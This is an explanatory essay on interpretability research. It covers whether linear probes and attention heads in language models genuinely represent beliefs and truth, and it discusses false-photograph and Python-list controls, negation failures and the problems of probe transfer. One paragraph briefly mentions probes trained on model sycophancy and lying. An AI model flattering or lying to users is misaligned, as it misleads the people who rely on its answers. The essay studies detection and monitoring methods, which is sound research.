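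Here *k* is the number of wordings, *n* is the number of blocks of items, and σ²ₘ is the variance between the models' underlying scores. σ²ₘw measures how much the differences between models change across wordings, σ²ₘᵢ measures how much they change across blocks, and σ²ᵣₑₛ is the remaining variance. A coefficient of 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.80.

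A wording can change how models rank if it favours some models over others, but not if it raises every model's score equally. Averaging over *k* wordings divides the variance from these uneven effects by *k*, whereas adding more items does not reduce it.

With one wording, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The 0.021 limit implies that σ²ₘw is about 47 times as large as σ²ₘ, since 1/(1 + 47) ≈ 0.021. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough to reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest, but that no number would be enough given the much smaller differences measured. These estimates are based on four models. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, the coefficients varied a good deal, but the highest was only 0.263.

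In the texts used for scoring, a classifier using word counts separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993, so even a high score would have been weak evidence that a model detected a test.

Bortoletto and colleagues compared belief probes across models using mainly one dataset and one prompt. The 20-point gap between Llama-2-13B and Pythia-12B may well persist with other wordings, because it is large and the probes were trained on labelled examples, unlike the directions that Noël studied. But testing the same probes on more BigToM stories would not show whether the gap persists with other wordings.

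### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers have tested truth probes on unfamiliar data more thoroughly than they have tested belief probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained truth probes on statements about several topics, including animals, cities and companies, and tested them on a topic left out of training. The probes did well, which suggested that they detected truth regardless of topic.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, largely reproduced this success with LLaMA-30B, but then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Five of the six probes did worse than chance. They then added negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the scientific facts they would test, but the new probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann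 concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in even slightly more general ones.

This could happen if the probe learned whether a statement would be true with any "not" removed. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product *t* × *p* encodes this property. Among affirmative statements, *t* and *t* × *p* are equal, so a probe can learn either. Among negated statements they are opposite, so a probe that had learned the product would get every one wrong. Moving from cities to animals could not reveal this, because the training statements were nearly all affirmative.

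Later results are more mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four and on some tests of honesty. Probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not work on the five types, and a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on them, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But a probe trained on all the datasets worked well on every one. The paper concludes that general truth directions exist, and that poor transfer from a single dataset does not rule them out.

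A probe trained on everything could, however, succeed without a general direction. It might add up several specialised detectors,

w = w₁ + w₂ + … ,

each of which responds only to differences within its own dataset. The sum would then classify all the datasets correctly even if their detectors had nothing in common. Leaving one dataset out of training and testing the probe on it would address this. The successful transfer among the five types of truth is better evidence for a shared direction, at least across those types.

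### Interpreting a failure

When a probe trained on one set of stories fails on new ones without retraining, it may have learned a cue that the new stories lack. But the model might also represent beliefs along different directions in different kinds of text, in which case the probe found a real representation of belief that applies only to stories like those in its training set.

The truth probes offer some evidence that this can happen. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred considerably better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models than in the chat models made from them. The datasets were the same, so their wording alone can't explain the difference. Further training must have changed how the models represent the texts, but it might have changed how they represent both the cues and truth.

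Training a new probe on the new stories is useful, as long as researchers also report the old probe's score.

| Old probe on the new stories | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The old and new stories share something that predicts the label, either the belief or a cue. |
| Near chance | High | The old probe relied on a cue, or the model uses different directions for the two kinds of story. |
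| Below chance | High | The old probe relied on something that goes with the opposite label in the new stories. |
| Near chance | Near chance | The label is hard to decode from the new stories at all, so the failure reveals little about the old probe. |

If the old probe scores near chance and the new one scores high, researchers can test the old probe on edited versions of its original stories, such as the one in which Lena tells Ravi about the move. If it gets these wrong, it was probably relying on the phrase "does not see". If it gets them right but fails on another dataset, it is more likely to be using a representation tied to one kind of text. In either case, the probe is unreliable for monitoring real conversations.

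### Interpreting a success

A probe can also transfer because both datasets contain the same cue. The earlier bound on a probe's error, δ + ε, still applies, with both fractions measured on the new stories. Even if these stories have different characters, settings and plots, the probe will do well if the cue usually matches the label and the probe seldom misreads the cue.

A new dataset's value as a test therefore depends on how often the suspected cue disagrees with the label, not on how different its stories look. Researchers can check this before testing the probe by running rules such as "accept the place mentioned last" on the new stories.

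BigToM and ToMi share at least one such cue, because the last state or container a story mentions is normally the actual one in both. An oracle probe that relied on this cue would probably transfer between them. Transfer of a protagonist probe would be more interesting, because characters in ToMi miss events by leaving the room, while those in BigToM fail to see them. Transfer would therefore rule out reliance on the phrase "does not see", but the probe could still be combining a general signal that someone missed an event with whether the statement names the earlier state or container.

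Truth probes have the same problem. Those in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* work well on other datasets, but the paper warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is. True statements tend to be more likely than false ones in most datasets, so testing on more of them would not necessarily separate truth from likelihood. Even if a belief probe transferred to every kind of story about people, the signal it detects might not be specific to minds, since Sahin and colleagues found a similar signal for photographs that no longer match the scene.

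## Photographs, code and other controls that involve no mind

When Anne moves the marble, Sally's belief goes out of date, and so would a photograph of the marble in the basket or a note saying where it is. A probe could therefore get every story like this right by detecting outdated information in general. Careful wording can't remove this confound. Ravi may miss the move because he is asleep, in the garden or on the phone, but his belief is still false exactly when his information is out of date. To find out whether a probe does this, researchers need texts in which something other than a mind holds the outdated information.

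### The false-photograph task

The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik published a photograph task for children in 1990, and brain-imaging researchers later adapted it for adults. In a version that *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* quotes, Julia takes a picture of an ice cream van in front of a pond, the van moves to the market place, and the reader must say where the van is in the picture. In the matching belief story, Julia sees the van go to the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall, and the reader must say where she will look for it. A meta-analysis, *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, lists 15 imaging studies that compared false beliefs with photographs.

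According to *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*, the two sets of stories match in structure and mental effort, and both have inaccurate content, but only the belief stories require the reader to represent a person. In brain imaging studies, the temporoparietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex consistently respond more to the belief stories.

The picture of the van by the pond is an imperfect match for Julia's false belief. It correctly shows where the van was when she took it, while her belief is about where the van is now, and is wrong. A signpost or a printed timetable would be a closer comparison, since people read those as describing the present. Some of the difference between beliefs and photographs could therefore come from whether they describe the present or the past, and not from the presence of a mind.

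### The same test on human neurons

The photograph test for a probe has a precedent in neuroscience. For *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans* (2021), Jamali, Grannan and colleagues recorded 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of 11 patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients listened to short stories and answered a question after each one. The researchers then trained linear decoders on the neurons' firing rates, much as one trains a probe on a model's activations. Jamali, Williams and Cai adapted trials from this experiment for their 2023 probing study of language models.

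In a false-belief story, "you" and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. In the true-belief version, Tom also leaves, but you open the jar without moving it. The photograph stories have the same two endings, but you first take a picture of the jar, and the question is where the jar is in the picture.

Individually, 49 of the neurons distinguished false beliefs from true ones, and together they did so with 78% accuracy. When decoders trained on beliefs were applied unchanged to outdated and up-to-date photographs, their accuracy was 50%, which is chance level.

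This result also rules out a simpler cue, the jar's movement. The jar moves in the false-belief story but not in the true-belief one, so a decoder could have told them apart by detecting the move. But the jar also moves in only one of the two photograph stories, so a decoder for movement would have worked there too. In a further control, Tom watches the move through the window, so his belief is true even though the jar has moved. The neurons' activity distinguished these stories from the false-belief ones 77% of the time.

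The photograph stories could also be decoded from the same region, where 46 neurons distinguished outdated photographs from current ones. Of these, 11 were among the 49 that distinguished false beliefs from true ones. If the two properties were independent, the expected overlap would be 49 × 46/212 ≈ 10.6 neurons, so neurons that carried one signal were no more likely than others to carry the other. Jamali and colleagues conclude that the 49 neurons reflected another person's beliefs and not the physical state of things. The evidence comes from a small sample of neurons in a few patients, but belief probes need this kind of design.

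### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

In language models, the corresponding comparison has so far given the opposite result. Sahin and colleagues wrote three story templates, about a food truck, a change of hair colour and a library book, each with a belief version and a photograph version. In the food truck stories, the truck always moves, unlike the jar. In one belief story, Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In the other, she watches him move it before she leaves. In the photograph versions, a photographer takes a picture of the truck either before or after the move.

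The third version is a few lines of Python. The program creates a list called *a* and a second name, *b*, then changes *a*. The question is what *b* contains afterward. If the program sets `b = a.copy()`, *b* is a separate copy and stays the same. If it sets `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so *b* changes too. Like the old photograph or Alice's mistaken belief, a copy preserves an earlier state, but nobody would say that the copy believes anything.

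#### Reading the correlations

The researchers tested which of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct register that a record is outdated. They ran the model on two matched prompts, one with an outdated record and one with a current record. They copied one head's output from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference between the two possible answers moved. Repeating this for every head gives a profile of 1,920 numbers for each task, and two profiles correlate strongly if the same heads matter in both tasks.

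The correlation was 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. A high correlation is not guaranteed, since the profiles of the heads that register an outdated belief and the heads that fetch the answer correlated at only 0.26. Shared story wording can't be the main reason for the similarity, because the belief and photograph stories share far more words with each other than with a Python program, yet their correlation was the lowest of the three.

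A head could still matter in two tasks while doing something different in each. To test this, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 heads that register outdated beliefs. For each task, they calculated how the heads' average outputs differed between outdated and current records. They then scaled these differences to the size typical of the task being tested and added them to the heads' outputs while the model processed other prompts. The table gives the resulting shift in the model's preference, as a percentage of the shift produced by the tested task's own differences.

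| Where the directions came from | Effect on belief prompts | Effect on photograph prompts | Effect on code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions from photographs moved the answers about beliefs slightly more than directions from beliefs did, even though the belief directions had an advantage, because the researchers calculated them from the same prompts they used for testing. Shuffling the directions among the attention heads removed nearly all of the effect.

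Belief directions had only about two thirds of the full effect on photographs and a third on code. They may mix a shared signal with something found only in belief stories that has little influence on the answers. Because the researchers fixed the overall size of each direction, a mixed direction would contain less of the shared signal and so be weaker than the photograph direction on both kinds of story, which matches the results. The part found only in belief stories might have to do with minds, or only with the wording of the three belief templates.

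#### Order of mention, again

The stories are also confounded, because they always mention the outdated location first and the current location second. A signal for "outdated" therefore can't be distinguished from a signal for "use the earlier location". With the Python programs, the researchers could separate the two by adding filler and varying which list item the question asked about.

Across 144 programs, the outputs of the heads chosen on belief stories were similar when the programs agreed on whether a copy was made (a correlation of 0.78), and depended much less on where the relevant item was in the text (0.30 at most). Copying these heads' outputs from one program to another changed the model's preference even when the answer was at the same position in both. Position therefore does not fully explain the results in code. The claim that it plays no larger part in the stories is an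 extrapolation.

In a second set of programs, a copied list could be out of date in one item and still correct in another. The heads' outputs reflected whether the list as a whole was out of date, but hardly reflected whether the particular item was. Position was a stronger influence in these programs, so the result needs some caution. If the same holds for stories about people, a belief probe that relies on this signal would make a predictable mistake. Suppose Ravi is asleep while Lena moves his passport, and his keys stay in the drawer. Because he missed the move, the probe might report a false belief about the keys, although he is right about them. Stories of this kind would be easy to add to a test set.

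#### What the experiment leaves open

Sahin and colleagues say that models could be using strategies tied to a template because the stories are so regular, though any such template would have to be abstract enough to cover code. They also compared beliefs and photographs in Gemma-2-27B-it and again found that the relevant heads overlapped, but they tested the transfer of directions only in Qwen.

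They also stress that failing to find a mechanism specific to beliefs doesn't show that none exists. The number of heads with a reliable effect isn't clear evidence of one. Qwen had 49 for beliefs and only 19 for photographs, but the threshold was stricter for photographs, and Gemma had fewer for beliefs (38) than for photographs (47).

Another weakness of the photograph stories, but not of the code, is that they may contain a false belief. If Bob moves the truck after the photographer has taken the picture, the photographer may be mistaken about where the truck is. A model that tracked every character's beliefs could register this false belief, which would make the photograph stories resemble the belief stories. In the human experiment, "you" both take the picture and move the jar, so nobody is misled. The overlap between beliefs and Python is therefore more persuasive evidence, even though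 the directions transferred less well from code.

### Decoding a value without decoding a belief

The results so far concern whether a belief is out of date. A similar problem arises with the many probes meant to reveal what someone believes, such as which colour Anna thinks the cup is.

Steele and colleagues used texts about a cup that Anna believes is blue but is really red. They searched the activation for a small set of directions that holds the believed colour, meaning that replacing this part with its counterpart from another text makes the model give the other text's colour when asked what Anna thinks. They then made the same replacement for questions about the cup's real colour. It had 95% as much effect on these as on the belief questions in Qwen2.5-14B, and 89% as much in Mistral-7B. In OLMo-2-7B, directions found with belief questions had 89% as much effect on reality questions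 as on belief questions, and directions found with reality questions had 85% as much effect on belief questions as on reality questions. The results were similar for texts about materials instead of colours.

The researchers call this part a value slot, since it holds a colour without marking whose colour it is. A probe that reads the slot would decode "blue" from both "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "In reality the cup is blue". Even if it were perfectly accurate on belief sentences, it would be more natural to say that it decodes the colour the text gives for the cup. The team found with a clause-decoding probe that other parts of the same activation do distinguish the two clauses, so a probe on the full activation may not have this limitation. Researchers can check this by training the probe on belief sentences and testing it on reality sentences. If it does equally well on both, its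 success is not specific to beliefs.

The slot stores more than the word after "believes". Directions found with stated beliefs also controlled the model's answers when it had to infer the belief from what a character saw, and vice versa. In the base models, they kept 74% to 97% of their original effect. The model apparently stores what it infers about Carol's view of the cup in the same place as a plain fact about it.

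Belief and reality questions depend on different routers, the components that select which colour to report. Each router had at most a fifth of its effect on the questions that the other controls. Even so, the belief router may not be specific to minds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compared beliefs with other contexts in which things differ from reality, using texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." A router found with any one of four types of context (counterfactual, fictional, temporal or belief) also controlled the other three, and belief was not distinct from the rest. The transfer index was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models of about three billion parameters. A probe that used this component could therefore respond to any context other than present reality, whether it was Anna's opinion, a film or yesterday.

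### Units that respond differently to minds

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) did find parts of language models that distinguish stories about minds from stories about photographs. It used functional localisation, a brain-imaging method that looks for whatever responds differently to a target task than to a control task. The targets included stories about false beliefs and unfulfilled desires. The controls covered outdated photographs and other records (such as a printed bus timetable), hidden mechanical causes (a bottle that bursts in a freezer), and plain descriptions of people and of things. GPT-5 wrote 100 new stories of each type.

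In 20 models, the researchers recorded every unit (a single number in a layer's output) just before the model had to answer. They selected the units that differed most between targets and controls, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. If those units help with theory of mind, zeroing them should lower performance on theory-of-mind tests more than zeroing the same number of unselective units.

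The predicted difference was very small when averaged over all models and all eight ways of selecting units, at an estimated 0.06 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11). If this is in log-odds, as is normal for such regressions, it amounts to at most about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Units selected with the false-belief and desire stories had a clearer effect of 0.27, or up to about seven points. Five of the eight selections showed no reliable difference of the predicted kind.

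A unit can pass this selection without distinguishing beliefs from photographs, because the main method pools all the controls. It might respond to stories in which someone acts and not to descriptions of penguins. A stricter method, used for some of the selections, compares every target with every control separately and keeps the lowest result:

mᵢ = min over j, k of T(i, target j, control k),

where *T* is the t-statistic for unit *i*, a measure of how reliably its activation differs between two sets of stories. With this method, the effect for the false-belief and desire stories fell to 0.14, with an interval that just reached zero. Even here there is a complication, because the paper describes ranking the units by the absolute value of *mᵢ*. A unit that responded much *less* to one target than to one control could then qualify as well.

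In a follow-up on 13 of the models, zeroing the selected units hurt performance most on entity tracking, a task about which box contains which object. This held for most selections, including those with the clearest effects on theory of mind, and suggests that the units may have a more general function. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that theory of mind may rely partly on the mechanisms used for entity tracking and partly on social reasoning.

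Their results and those of Sahin and colleagues can both be right, because they measured different things. Let *m* be +1 for a story about a belief and −1 for one about a photograph, and let *d* be +1 if the record is outdated and −1 if it is current. The average response of any unit, head or probe to the four kinds of story can be written as

g = α + βm + γd + δmd.

Here β is the response to the presence of a mind, γ is the response to outdated records of any kind, and δ is the part of the response to outdatedness that depends on whether a mind is involved. The localisation study compared false beliefs with outdated photographs, which gives a difference of 2β + 2δ. A unit that responds to any story about a person's thoughts has a large β and passes this test, whatever its δ. Sahin and colleagues compared outdated with current records within each task, which cancels β and gives γ + δ for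 beliefs and γ − δ for photographs. Similar effects in both tasks mean that δ is small compared with γ. The human neurons showed no difference on average between outdated and current photographs, so γ and δ were about equal.

### The test for a probe

In the photograph test, a researcher trains a probe to distinguish false beliefs from true ones, then applies it unchanged to outdated and current photographs. No study appears to have done this with a language model. Sahin and colleagues came close when they used belief stories to choose attention heads and then examined those heads on Python programs, but they studied whole heads rather than a trained direction.

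In the photograph version of the story about Ravi's keys, a wall camera could photograph the room either before or after Lena moves the keys from the drawer to the shelf. The keys should move in every story, so that the move itself doesn't predict whether the photograph is out of date. An automatic camera avoids the problem of the mistaken photographer. AUC is a better measure than accuracy here because the β term may raise or lower the probe's output for all the photographs at once.

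The photograph test is informative only when used alongside new belief stories. The table gives the scores of four idealised probes that are all perfect on training stories in which Ravi "sees" or "does not see" the move.

| What the probe detects | New belief stories: Ravi is asleep or keeps watch | Photographs taken before or after the move |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "does not see" | 50% | 50% |
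| The move is the last event in the story | 100% | 100% |
| A record of any kind is outdated | 100% | 100% |
| A person's information is outdated | 100% | 50% |

A probe that does as well on photographs as on new belief stories is using something the two have in common. This could be a general signal for outdated records, in which case the probe has not found a representation specific to belief. It could also be a surface cue such as the order in which the story mentions events, since a story told in order puts the move last whenever the record is outdated. Telling some of the stories out of order ("The camera took its picture after Lena had moved the keys") would separate these two explanations.

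A probe that reads a mind-specific representation should score at chance on photograph stories. But a probe that detects the phrase "does not see" would also score at chance, because the stories don't use that phrase about cameras. Chance accuracy therefore supports a mind-specific representation only if the probe also succeeds on new belief stories. As with any failed transfer, researchers also need to train a second probe on the photograph stories to check that the model encodes the relevant information, as the human neurons did.

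Scores in between are likely, given how unevenly Sahin and colleagues' directions transferred, and they are the hardest to interpret. A drop from 90% on new belief stories to 70% on photographs could mean that the probe combines a general signal with a mind-specific one, or equally that photograph stories, like any new template, are worded less like the training data. Training a probe on photographs and testing it on beliefs helps a little. If it does as well as a probe trained on beliefs, there is no evidence that the mind-specific signal contributes anything.

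A score well below chance would mean that δ is larger than γ, so the probe responds to outdated photographs as it does to true beliefs. This might happen if the probe relied on whether the main character is well informed, and the photograph stories mentioned someone who watches the keys move after the picture is taken.

Outdated photographs are not a control for every false belief, because some false beliefs were never true. In a story from the imaging literature, John tells Emily that his car is a Porsche when it is a Ford. Emily's belief was false from the start, so the matching control is a record that was also wrong from the start, such as a misprinted label. Testing a probe on both outdated photographs and misprinted labels would show whether it detects a change in the world or any mismatch between a record and the world.

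### Whether a general mechanism is enough

A probe that transfers fully to photographs and code may still have found a representation of belief, depending on what one thinks counts as such a representation.

Developmental psychologists have long debated a similar question about children. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* describes two positions. One is that people have a dedicated, innate system for thinking about beliefs. The other is that children come to understand false beliefs as general abilities improve, such as working memory, inhibition and the grasp of alternative representations of the world, which they also use to reason about things other than minds. On the second view, human theory of mind also relies on general abilities, but nobody concludes from this that people fail to represent beliefs.

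The same reasoning applies to models. If a model detects that Alice's information about the truck is out of date, retrieves the old location and uses it to predict where she will go, it has done what the task requires. Using the same machinery for Python lists doesn't disqualify it, just as we can count money even though we use the same arithmetic for apples. The model does need to apply the mechanism to the right person, and the evidence for that is weaker. Rivière and colleagues found signs of a signal that indicates someone in the story is mistaken but is not firmly linked to that person. Sahin and colleagues note that models still need to be tested on stories that require keeping Alice's and Bob's information separate.

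The opposing argument is that beliefs have properties that photographs lack. Ravi's belief changes when someone tells him the news, and it can become false if they lie. It combines with what he wants to produce an action, and other people can have beliefs about it. It also depends on how he thinks of a thing. If the keys in the drawer are Lena's spare set, a photograph of the keys is a photograph of Lena's spare set, but Ravi can believe that the keys are in the drawer without believing that Lena's spare set is. A mechanism that only checks whether a record is up to date captures none of this. On this view, the model handles false-belief stories because they require only the part of theory of mind that also applies to photographs.

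Both sides can accept all the experiments described here. Sahin and colleagues write that their results don't establish whether the models "also perform mentalizing", and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether what they found counts as belief. The disagreement would be easier to test with stories in which beliefs and photographs behave differently. Sahin and colleagues propose one in which a character sees an object move and then hears, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. The character's belief would become false, while a photograph taken after the move would stay correct.

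The difference matters in practice for someone who wants to monitor a model. A probe for outdated records would correctly flag a user who thinks last year's timetable still applies, but it might also flag a user who knows the timetable is old and pastes it in to find out what has changed.
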